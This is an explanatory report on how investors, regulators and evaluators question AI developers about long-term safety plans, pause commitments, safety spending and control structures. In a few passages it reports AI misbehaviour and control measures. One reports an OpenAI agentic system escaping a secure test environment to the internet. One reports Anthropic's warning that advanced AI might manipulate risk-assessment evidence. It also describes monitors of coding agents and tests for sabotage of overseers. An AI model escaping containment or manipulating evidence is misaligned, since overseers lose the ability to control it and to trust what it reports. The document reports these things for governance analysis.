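# How investors, regulators and other outsiders engage with AI developers on long-term safety plans

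## The companies, the outsiders and what a long-term safety plan contains

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. There are only a few, and their leaders say openly that the technology is moving too fast. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, collects their statements from September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still had to be worked out. According to the paper, the difficulty is that each company can slow only its own pace.

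Statements like these give outsiders a reason to ask what the companies plan to do about later, stronger systems. Suppose a pension fund asks a developer under what conditions it would stop training a model. Training is the long and expensive computation that produces a model, so the fund is asking whether the company would ever decline to build a stronger system, a bigger decision than delaying a product. How much of an answer the fund gets depends first on which company it asks.

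### The developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It was the first major AI lab to go public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It filed a prospectus confidentially with the US securities regulator in June, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026), and plans to list in 2027. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2026, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic files confidentially for IPO* (2026). SpaceX listed in June. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which is listed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are also listed and develop their own models. Comparisons of developers often include DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

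If the fund simply tracks the S&P 500, then in late November 2026 it owned shares in Alphabet and Meta but not in Anthropic or SpaceX, which had not yet joined the index. It would be asking Alphabet about one activity inside a very large business, and it would probably be approaching OpenAI without being a shareholder. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, points out that even OpenAI's full financial results are not public while it stays private.

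### Who asks, and on what footing

An asset owner is an institution, such as a pension fund, an insurer or a university endowment, that holds money for the people who will eventually need it. An asset manager invests such money for a fee, and often votes the shares and meets the companies on the owner's behalf. The pension fund can therefore put its question to a company directly or through its manager. Several other kinds of outsider want to know about the same plans, for different reasons and with very different rights.

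| Outsider | What it wants to know | Standing to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Asset owner | Whether the developer's conduct threatens the fund's shares in it, or the wider economy on which the rest of the portfolio depends | A shareholder's rights, if it holds shares; otherwise goodwill |
| Asset manager | Whether the company governs its risks well enough to protect clients' money | The votes and meetings that come with clients' shares |
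| Venture investor | Whether the company will grow and reach a sale or a listing | Contract, often with information rights and sometimes a board seat |
| Strategic investor, such as a chip or cloud supplier | The same, and how much computing the developer will buy | Contract, plus the commercial relationship |
| Regulator | Whether the developer obeys the law, including any duty to follow its own safety policy | Statute |
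| Government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | What a model can do, especially in weapons and cyberattacks | Mostly agreement with the developer |
| Independent evaluator | Whether the developer's claims about its models hold up | Agreement with the developer, which settles what the evaluator sees |
| Civil society group | Which risks the public is running, and which companies do worst | No special right; it can ask, and publish what it finds |

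The asset owner's motive is the least obvious of these. The *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) from SHARE, a Canadian organisation that advises institutional investors, separates idiosyncratic risks, which affect a single asset, from systemic ones, which affect assets across sectors or countries. Railpen, which invests the pensions of British railway workers, describes itself as a "universal owner", meaning that its holdings are spread so widely that it cannot escape damage to the economy as a whole. Such a fund has reason to ask the question about stopping because a developer that pulled ahead by skipping precautions might raise the value of one holding while endangering all the others.

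Few investors have got that far. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a brief from the shareholder group Majority Action, finds that investors embraced the gains from AI faster than they adjusted their priorities as owners, and that the lag is worst in the United States. PRI, a UN-backed network of investors, noted that investors' views were largely absent from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. This may be partly because of how investors organise the work. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, drew on 60 interviews and on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries. Most of those who attended the roundtables came from teams that deal with listed shares. Until June 2026, those teams had no shares in Anthropic, OpenAI or the owner of xAI, so they could not question these companies as shareholders.

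Much of what investors ask concerns how ordinary companies use AI. Scottish Widows' *The AI challenge* lists bias assessments, ways of explaining an AI system's decisions, and human oversight where the stakes are high. Svystunova, of the asset manager Amundi, wants evidence of human oversight and continued monitoring as AI changes. These are sensible things to ask a bank that uses AI to approve loans, but an AI developer could answer all of them well without telling an investor anything about when it would stop training.

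Strategic investors have much closer ties to the developers. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were to invest a further $26 billion in Anthropic around its listing, according to a CBS text in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). They probably have the weakest commercial reason of any investors to ask about stopping, since a company that pauses training needs fewer chips. But Google and Microsoft are also rivals and might welcome a pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and they argue that having already committed money on this scale discourages any slowdown.

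Regulators are in the strongest position. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Evaluators and campaigners have to rely on access and publicity. The Future of Life Institute, a US advocacy group, grades the companies. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic came first, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A poor grade can embarrass a company but does not oblige it to do anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that outsiders at most labs can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

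### What a long-term safety plan contains

A long-term safety plan is a developer's account of how it will keep future, much more capable systems under control, and what it will do if it cannot. The plan may be spread over several documents, or it may be unwritten and known only to a few executives. Either way, an outsider can look for five parts.

The plan starts from a forecast of which capabilities the company expects and roughly when. The most important forecast is about AI that does AI research, because each generation of models could then speed up the next and leave people less time to check either. "Long-term" can be misleading here, because this could happen soon. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals, Anthropic (2026) calls it plausible that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers as soon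 as early 2027.

A forecast is of little use to the pension fund unless somebody can tell when it has come true, which is hard to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats the line as crossed if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The line is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize", which weakens any promise to stop at the line.

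The next part of a plan is the research meant to keep such systems controllable. Two common strands are interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise systems whose work they can no longer fully check. The fund would want to know what the research has to establish and by what level of capability, since a list of topics alone is not a plan.

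The fund asked about the conditions for slowing or stopping training. The word "training" matters because a company can withhold a finished model from customers and still build the next one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, treats halting deployment and halting development separately. Of twelve published policies, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, while Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development. Stopping development matters separately because a company may already be using an unreleased model internally, for instance to write the code that trains its successor.

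Someone has to decide whether to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that being able to recommend stopping is different from being able to stop. They would ask what triggers a decision to stop, who makes it, and whether it would hold if competitors continued. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on risk assessments, and the board and an independent trust are informed afterwards.

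Companies have the most trouble supplying the last part, which is what happens if the research fails. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of alignment at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, which would mean making systems far beyond human ability reliably pursue the goals people intend. Future of Life Institute's *Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) searched each company's publications for a strategy for controlling human-level AI and for numerical limits on the risk of failure. It found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, though it did find regular updates to the company's research and planning. A developer that told the fund "we would stop if we could not show the model was safe" would still need to explain what it would do after stopping and what would let training begin again.

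### Frameworks, risk reports and system cards

Developers publish several kinds of safety document, and readers can easily mistake one of them for the long-term safety plan. One kind is the safety framework, a policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. OpenAI's framework is typical in structure. When a model reaches a "High" level of capability, such as being able to help novices make known biological weapons, the company must have safeguards in place before release. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development.

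So a framework may well contain the sentence the pension fund is looking for, but it usually covers only the next level or two of risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for signatories to define at least one level of risk that their model has not yet reached. Safeguards for more distant levels may not exist. Anthropic once tried to list the controls that future models would need and gave up because it found such lists "overly rigid". It now describes the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for safety, which reflects the uncertainty more honestly but gives outsiders less to check. Frameworks also change. METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, including Anthropic's, but it relied on version 2.2 of that policy, which Anthropic replaced with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.

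A risk report is a developer's own assessment of how much danger its current models pose and why it judges that acceptable. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, covering its released models and any models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report must include the company's plans for monitoring and reducing the risks over time, so it looks ahead a little, but starts from existing models. A system card is narrower still. It is published with a particular model and describes how that model behaved in tests and what safeguards it has. The fund could learn from a system card that a new model showed no sign of sabotaging its overseers, and from a risk report why the company thinks such tests are good enough for now. Neither document has to explain what the company would do if the tests stopped working.

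The roadmap comes closer to a long-term plan than any of these, because it sets goals for capabilities that do not exist yet. The goals are not binding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, notes that the company calls them "no hard commitments" but accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it. In the May 2026 version, the latest target date is 1 July 2027, only months after the date when Anthropic thinks automated research could plausibly arrive. The company promises to set new goals over time, but for now the roadmap ends at about the point where a long-term plan would have to begin. Anthropic's full-time staff, board and trust receive the full text, while shareholders get the public version with passages removed.

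### Engagement, stewardship and the non-adversarial approach

Engagement is dialogue in which an outsider tries to understand or influence a company's conduct. Stewardship is the wider work an investor does as an owner, mainly engagement and voting, and does not include buying and selling. The pension fund is engaging when it writes to a developer, asks for a meeting and sends follow-up questions. If it later votes against a director because the answers were poor, it is still doing stewardship, but its relationship with the developer has changed.

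The non-adversarial approach consists of private questions and joint work on problems, rather than hostile votes, lawsuits, public campaigns and divestment (selling shares in protest). Most investors treat the two as stages. Scottish Widows, for instance, recommends engagement first and regards proxy voting (casting shareholders' votes at company meetings) as a suitable way to escalate where transparency or risk management is lacking. Companies presumably take a large shareholder's polite questions seriously partly because a vote could follow. A fund that holds no shares in a private company has no such vote, so it has to persuade the company that answering is worthwhile.

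The question about stopping development gives joint problem-solving a definite focus. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but its specific promises to delay development apply only when it has a significant lead over its competitors or strong evidence that they have strong safety measures of their own. It also admits that it will often lack the information to judge. A pension fund with shares in Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic could ask each of the four what it would need to see from the others before it agreed to stop.

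## What counts as meaningful insight into a plan

Suppose all four developers reply to the pension fund, one with a long policy document and another with a two-line assurance. The length of a reply is a poor guide to how much the fund has learned from it. A reply gives meaningful insight into a plan if it passes four tests: the company has disclosed the plan, the plan is specific enough that events could show the company had broken it, someone other than the company has checked it, and the fund can act on what it has learned.

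### Information asymmetry and due diligence

The fund needs tests because the developer knows much more than it does, a problem called information asymmetry. A developer knows how its unreleased models behave, how much computing power its safety researchers get, and whose view prevails when researchers want to delay a model. The fund mostly knows what the developer has chosen to tell it. If careful and careless developers publish similar documents, investors will value both kinds of developer alike, and the careful ones will get no return from the market for the cost of their precautions.

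Investors try to narrow the gap through due diligence, the investigation they make before committing money. They read contracts and accounts, question managers, and hire specialists to look at whatever they cannot judge themselves. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, count due diligence among four ways in which markets could govern AI, along with insurance, auditing and procurement standards. They treat the failure to measure AI risk as a market failure, and they express the value of a risky investment with a formula:

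RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the return (how widely the outcome could vary), and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. In an invented example, a fund expects a gain of 20, estimates σ at 30 and uses a λ of 0.5. The risk-adjusted value is 20 − (0.5 × 30) = 5, so the investment looks worth making. If due diligence shows that σ is really 50, the value falls to 20 − (0.5 × 50) = −5, and the fund should stay out. The company may have known the true σ all along. Tomei and colleagues add that λ is low when enthusiasm for AI is high, so investors may not look very hard for the true σ when it matters most.

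In the formula, E(X) covers only the investor's own returns from the investment and excludes harm to others unless somebody deliberately adds it. A universal owner, such as a pension fund, would bear much of that harm through the rest of its portfolio. Due diligence also tends to happen once, before the purchase, while a safety plan matters for as long as the fund holds the shares and can change at any time. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

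### Four tests of an answer

Disclosure comes first, because outsiders cannot assess a plan they have not seen. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.ai has an internal strategy for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) but has not made it public. The strategy may be excellent, but the pension fund cannot check, so for the fund it is about as useful as no strategy. Showing the document to the fund alone, under a confidentiality agreement, would count as disclosure, but the fund would lose the help of outside experts who might spot a flaw.

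Suppose a developer answers the fund's question in public: "We would stop training if we could not show the model was safe." The company has disclosed something, but it can still decide after the event what counts as showing safety, so it can claim to have kept its word whatever happens. Rosenbacke and colleagues say such an answer should include the name of the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that somebody else could measure, and a stop that the company has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A company that has never stopped anything can meet the last requirement by saying so. Anyone who calls a system safe should also say what would show it to be unsafe.

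They insist that a person make the decision rather than a committee. A fund could probably accept a committee if the record showed how each member voted, since the purpose is to find out afterwards who decided. They do not want outsiders to treat the number of stops as a score, and they think the number of decisions that changed after somebody objected is better evidence of control.

A better answer to the fund might be: "We will pause training if a model completes more than half of a fixed set of research tasks without human help, and the chief executive cannot restart it without a vote of the board." Events could show that the company had broken this promise, but the company chooses the tasks, runs them and is the only one to see the score. It has an interest in a score below one half. It could also make an honest mistake, and the risk of that grows as models improve. Anthropic warns that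 once AI can automate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence.

So somebody else has to check the plan, and the value of the review depends on what they check. An auditor can confirm that the rule about the board vote exists. A reviewer needs access to the models to confirm that the company ran the tasks properly. Competent evaluators might disagree about whether one half is the right threshold, because that is a scientific judgement. A fund that hears "an independent party has reviewed our plan" should ask which of these the reviewer checked and who paid for the review. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked developers similar questions about their evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties. Its reviewers concluded that almost no company obtains truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

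Even a sound check may not help the pension fund. The evaluator may report only to the company, its findings may come out eight months after the model finished training, or the fund may hold no shares and have nobody to complain to. Whether a finding is usable therefore depends on who receives it. A regulator that can impose a fine may be able to use a technical finding that a small shareholder cannot. The fund can ask a further question, vote, buy or sell, or take its concern to a regulator, and for each of these it needs the information before the decision and in a form it can compare from year to year. A developer does not control the fund's rights, so the fund may be unable to use its information even if the developer has done nothing wrong. The developer could still help by announcing in advance when it will next decide whether to train a larger model.

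An evaluator can sometimes check material that the public cannot see, as METR did when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. An outsider such as an investment fund then learns the evaluator's verdict but not the plan behind it. This is often the best available compromise for secret material, but the fund has to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of using its own.

### What the companies have published

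The most systematic attempt to find developers' long-term plans is "existential safety strategy", one of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute looks for a strategy for control, numerical limits on the risk of failure, a plan for the transition to human-level systems with clear criteria for halting, and an account of how the company would govern such systems afterwards. Its staff gather public documents and survey the companies, and a panel of seven experts then grades each company. The panel gives one grade for existential safety as a whole, which also covers monitoring of AI used inside the company, published safety research and support for outside researchers, so the strategy does not get a separate grade.

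*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous edition on 2 December 2025. The latest edition appeared in July 2026 and covers evidence up to 3 June. The institute found no numerical limit at any of the nine companies. For existential safety, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six failing grades. Five of the nine have published safety frameworks, and the institute traced what each has said about stopping.

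| Developer | Long-term strategy found | Earlier position on stopping | Position by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None explicit, but regular updates to research and planning | Pause scaling whenever it outruns the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures | Delay as needed, but only while the company believes it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | None explicit, but regular updates | Deploy only models that score "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until safeguards are specified; may adjust requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
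| Google DeepMind | None explicit, but regular updates | "Would" put development or deployment on hold; in the next version, "may" | No commitment |
| Meta | None, but has started to engage with the subject | Stop at the critical threshold | Develop with mitigations |
| xAI | None, and no sign that early efforts continued | Voluntary commitments in a draft framework | Fully shut down the relevant system until the company has a more targeted response |

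Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published neither a framework nor a strategy.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The finding is correct, but it can make the retreat look faster than it was. The institute's December 2025 edition still credited all four with commitments to pause, although OpenAI's current wording dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind had removed its commitment by September 2025. Only Anthropic and Meta changed their position on pausing between that edition and the one Axios covered. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, but it had already removed its commitment to pause. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the institute seems to have changed its assessment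 because it read existing documents more closely. Outsiders with a professional interest in these policies took months to notice that a promise had gone, which suggests that a pension fund reading them once a year would miss a lot.

There are also reasons for some caution about the grades. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panellists share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. Neither point affects the quotations about stopping, which anyone can check against the documents. The institute itself states a deeper limitation. Because companies control what they disclose, it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor strategy, and it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. An F for existential safety can therefore mean that a company has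 no plan or that it has one and keeps it private.

Developers publish plenty of material that falls short of an explicit strategy. Google DeepMind's safety team published perhaps the most worked-out technical approach in April 2025. It sorts the dangers into misuse, misalignment (a system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend), mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Against misalignment, it proposes training the model to behave well and surrounding it with security measures that limit the damage if the training fails. Before deploying a model, the company would have to argue either that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm or that the safeguards would catch any attempt. This is a real plan for reasoning about a dangerous model, and outside researchers can criticise it. But it is a team's research agenda, and a shareholder in Alphabet could not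 hold the company to it.

Anthropic's published thinking starts with a 2023 essay that described three futures, in which alignment proves easy, hard or somewhere in between, and listed six lines of research. For one of these, interpretability, Amodei set a target in 2025 of having tools that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Anthropic's policy now lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another, and the differences are informative. For the level at which AI could automate research, the company promises to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and misconduct. The industry recommendations add an internal usage policy that not even the chief executive could get around. Anthropic has not promised to adopt such a policy regardless of what others do. A fund could ask why, since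 a rule binding Anthropic's own chief executive does not obviously depend on competitors.

OpenAI has published five principles, including human control and "defence in depth", meaning several layers of safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also said in November 2025 that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. OpenAI has been more concrete about its present practice, describing a monitoring system in which one of its strongest models reads the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their written reasoning, and raises an alert when an agent seems to depart from what the user wanted. Outsiders can therefore ask specific questions, such as how many alerts there were and what followed. But they learn little from this description about what OpenAI would do with a system too capable for the monitor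 to supervise.

Meta's framework of April 2026 added loss of control as a risk category, with two scenarios to test. It also mentions broader concerns, such as models copying themselves or acquiring resources, but doesn't commit the company to assessing them. xAI's framework shows that numbers alone do not make a plan specific. It sets quantitative thresholds for a few risks, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, and no person or body designated to make that decision. A model could therefore exceed a threshold without anyone breaking a commitment.

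### Statements since the summer of 2026

By July 2026 the heads of several developers were talking more openly about pauses. Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that every such statement made a pause conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge.

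Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Future of Life Institute lists Amodei, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. The signatures are good evidence that senior people want help with slowing down, but they do not commit any company to a course of action if that help never comes.

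On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* with a three-step plan. Developers would first give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own, but the other two need partners. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the pension fund's question remains unanswered. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release broke no promise, because the only step the company had committed to alone did not limit releases.

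Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and wants them to confirm that companies follow their own safety practices. This implies that a company's reports are not enough by themselves, since the company chooses what goes into them. Altman also committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators. Musk's statement that "Dario is right" does not commit xAI to anything. The latest Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks in the institute's index are from April 2026.

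According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its agentic systems escaped a secure test environment and reached the internet, and it decided never to resume training that model. Most plans lack an actual stop like this. For the fund, it is stronger evidence than a sentence in a framework because it shows that somebody at OpenAI can stop a training run and was willing to. To learn what would happen next time, the fund would have to ask who made the decision, whether any written rule required it, and what conditions had to be met before training of the other models resumed.

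### A plan the company can rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the best-known promise to stop. It said it would pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February, replaced this with a weaker promise that depends on what competitors do.

Anthropic gave several reasons, mainly a collective action problem, in which each party's best course depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

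The thresholds had also not worked as Anthropic expected. In its announcement, the company writes that it had thought they would produce clear moments when it could show governments and rivals that a danger had arrived. Instead its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, they passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments also moved slowly. Some of the safeguards that the old policy envisaged for later models may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". It says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was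 easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity adds that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the old version was a less binding promise than readers had thought.

Critics think Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy is weaker than the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits the old policy with stronger safeguards and with prompting other companies to write frameworks. But he says the new one gives up hard commitments in favour of arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic itself, and that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat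 had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, said companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That goes too far as a description of Anthropic's policy, since the company still promises to maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse regardless of what rivals do.

Both sides are partly right, and they disagree about how much a revisable promise is worth. Anthropic could always have rewritten the old policy just before it became inconvenient. The policy was valuable because rewriting it in public would be embarrassing, and Anthropic did face that embarrassment in February. If Anthropic would never have kept the promise under pressure, investors are better informed now that it has said so, but if it would have kept it even some of the time, they have lost a safeguard.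 Nobody outside the company can tell which is true, and possibly nobody inside it can either.

The fund can assess whether the new commitment is specific, and on that measure the change looks like a loss. Under the old commitment, an outsider could at least try to judge whether Anthropic's safeguards matched its models. The new one depends partly on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, and an outsider can't observe that belief or measure the lead precisely. The fund could reasonably ask for terms that make commitments harder to revise without forbidding revision: notice before Anthropic weakens a commitment, written reasons, and a vote by people with no financial stake in the outcome. The policy already has a changelog, which helps with the reasons. A notice period would matter more because it would let others object before the change took effect.

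### The 6% figure

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. Hindustan Times compares this with the company's prospectus, which gives no figure for safety spending. The percentage is more useful to an investor than an assurance that safety is a priority, but an investor can learn very little from it alone.

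The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing, and developers also use a great deal of computing to answer customers' requests. If research took 40% of Anthropic's computing that week (an invented figure), safety work would have had 2.4% of the total. The share also depends on what the company counts as safety. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully improves both the product and its safety, so a company could classify it as either product or safety work.

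Safety's share of computing can also fall while the amount it receives rises. Suppose research uses 100 units of computing this year and safety gets 6 of them. Next year research uses 200 units and safety's share falls to 4%. Safety researchers would then have 8 units, a third more than before, though the lower share could look like neglect. They might still be falling behind if the larger models needed more than a third more work to check. Some safety work, such as reading transcripts and deciding who may stop a training run, needs little computing and mostly takes people's time.

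The week Anthropic chose may have been typical, or it may have fallen just before a release, when testing is heaviest. The fund would need to know how Anthropic chose it and what the other weeks looked like.

Anthropic has disclosed the figure but promised nothing about it, so a drop to 3% next July would break no commitment. The fund can use the figure mainly as a starting point for questions. It could ask Anthropic to report the same figure every quarter, using a fixed definition of safety work, along with the total amount of computing and the number of staff, and to have an evaluator confirm the classification. It could also ask how Anthropic decided that 6% was enough. To answer, Anthropic would have to explain what the safety research is supposed to achieve before the next generation of models arrives, which would connect the number to a plan.

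### Reasons for saying less

Developers have respectable reasons for withholding parts of a plan. Anthropic says it may redact risk reports to comply with the law, protect intellectual property and privacy, or keep the public safe. Meta's framework allows it to remove trade secrets, and Meta promises to explain each redaction unless doing so would create undue risk. xAI cites public safety, national security and intellectual property in its framework. These reasons justify withholding some parts of a plan more than others.

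Trade secrets cover training methods and any research result that would help a competitor build a better model. They might also cover forecasts, since rivals could infer a company's progress from the date it expects to automate its research. But Anthropic has published such a forecast, so the commercial damage is presumably bearable. A competitor would probably gain little from learning who at a rival company can halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues base their proposal on this distinction, asking companies to publish how they make decisions but leave out what their models can do.

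Security is a better reason for secrecy than commercial interest, because disclosing security details could hurt people outside the company. A developer should not publish the weaknesses in its safeguards or the steps by which a model might help somebody make a weapon. It may also need to hide the contents of some tests, in case later models learn to recognise them. But it can still tell the public that a test exists, who ran it and whether the model passed, and give the details to a smaller audience. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new biological weapons and share recommendations about them with policymakers. When a developer cites security, the fund can ask which outsiders have seen the withheld part, and it would be worrying if none had.

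Honest uncertainty is the hardest of the reasons to dismiss. Anthropic has given up on listing safeguards for future models, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The trouble with the biology tests suggests this is true. If a company invented precise safeguards for systems several generations away, its plan would seem specific but give investors no reliable information.

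A company can decide what to do while the evidence is unclear, even if it doesn't yet know what the evidence will look like. For example, it can decide whether training continues or waits during an inconclusive test. Anthropic says that in ambiguous cases so far it has put the stronger safeguards in place as a precaution, so a developer can evidently adopt a default and state it. It can also say who decides, and on what date it will next review the parts of the plan it has had to leave blank.

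None of the three reasons is a strong excuse for not saying what happens after a stop. A developer could say who may restart training, what evidence they would need, and whether its staff would keep using the suspended model in the meantime. These answers would not give away a training method or help an attacker. If the developer has not yet worked them out, the fund would want to know that too.

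## Who controls an AI developer, compared with an ordinary listed company

In an ordinary listed company, one share carries one vote. Shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, selects and oversees the chief executive, who runs the staff. If such a company trained AI models, the pension fund could influence a decision to stop by helping to elect cautious directors, and those directors could replace a chief executive who refused to pause. A fund with 1% of the shares would need many allies and would rarely win. But directors answer shareholders' letters in large part because they know shareholders can remove them.

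Shareholders can also put resolutions to a vote, but in the United States these are usually non-binding, so a majority vote to pause training would only be strong advice. The power to replace directors matters more. Most large American companies now elect every director each year, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes, so directors always have to consider their shareholders. Microsoft and Amazon, which each have a single class of voting shares, are close to this model. Each of the other leading American developers departs from it in a different way.

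### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected this structure to lead some investors to discount the stock.

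The status mainly gives directors more discretion. If they delay a profitable model on safety grounds, shareholders will find it harder to argue that the directors neglected their duty. But the law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets, and the people affected by the company's conduct get no vote. A board could weigh every interest honestly and still release the model, so the pension fund still needs to know who chooses the board.

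Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The table combines two accounts of its prospectus, one in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and the other by Mowshowitz.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
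| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general shareholder matters | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally no other votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Special matters only | None |

The founders' Class F share was a late addition. The first draft of the prospectus did not include it and left control with the trust, according to *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*, The National Law Review's comparison of the seven drafts. In August, Weinberg and Pau (2026) reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that Anthropic was preparing the extra votes to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic says the whole structure has no direct precedent among public companies,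 according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, although the founders' part resembles an arrangement at the software company Palantir.

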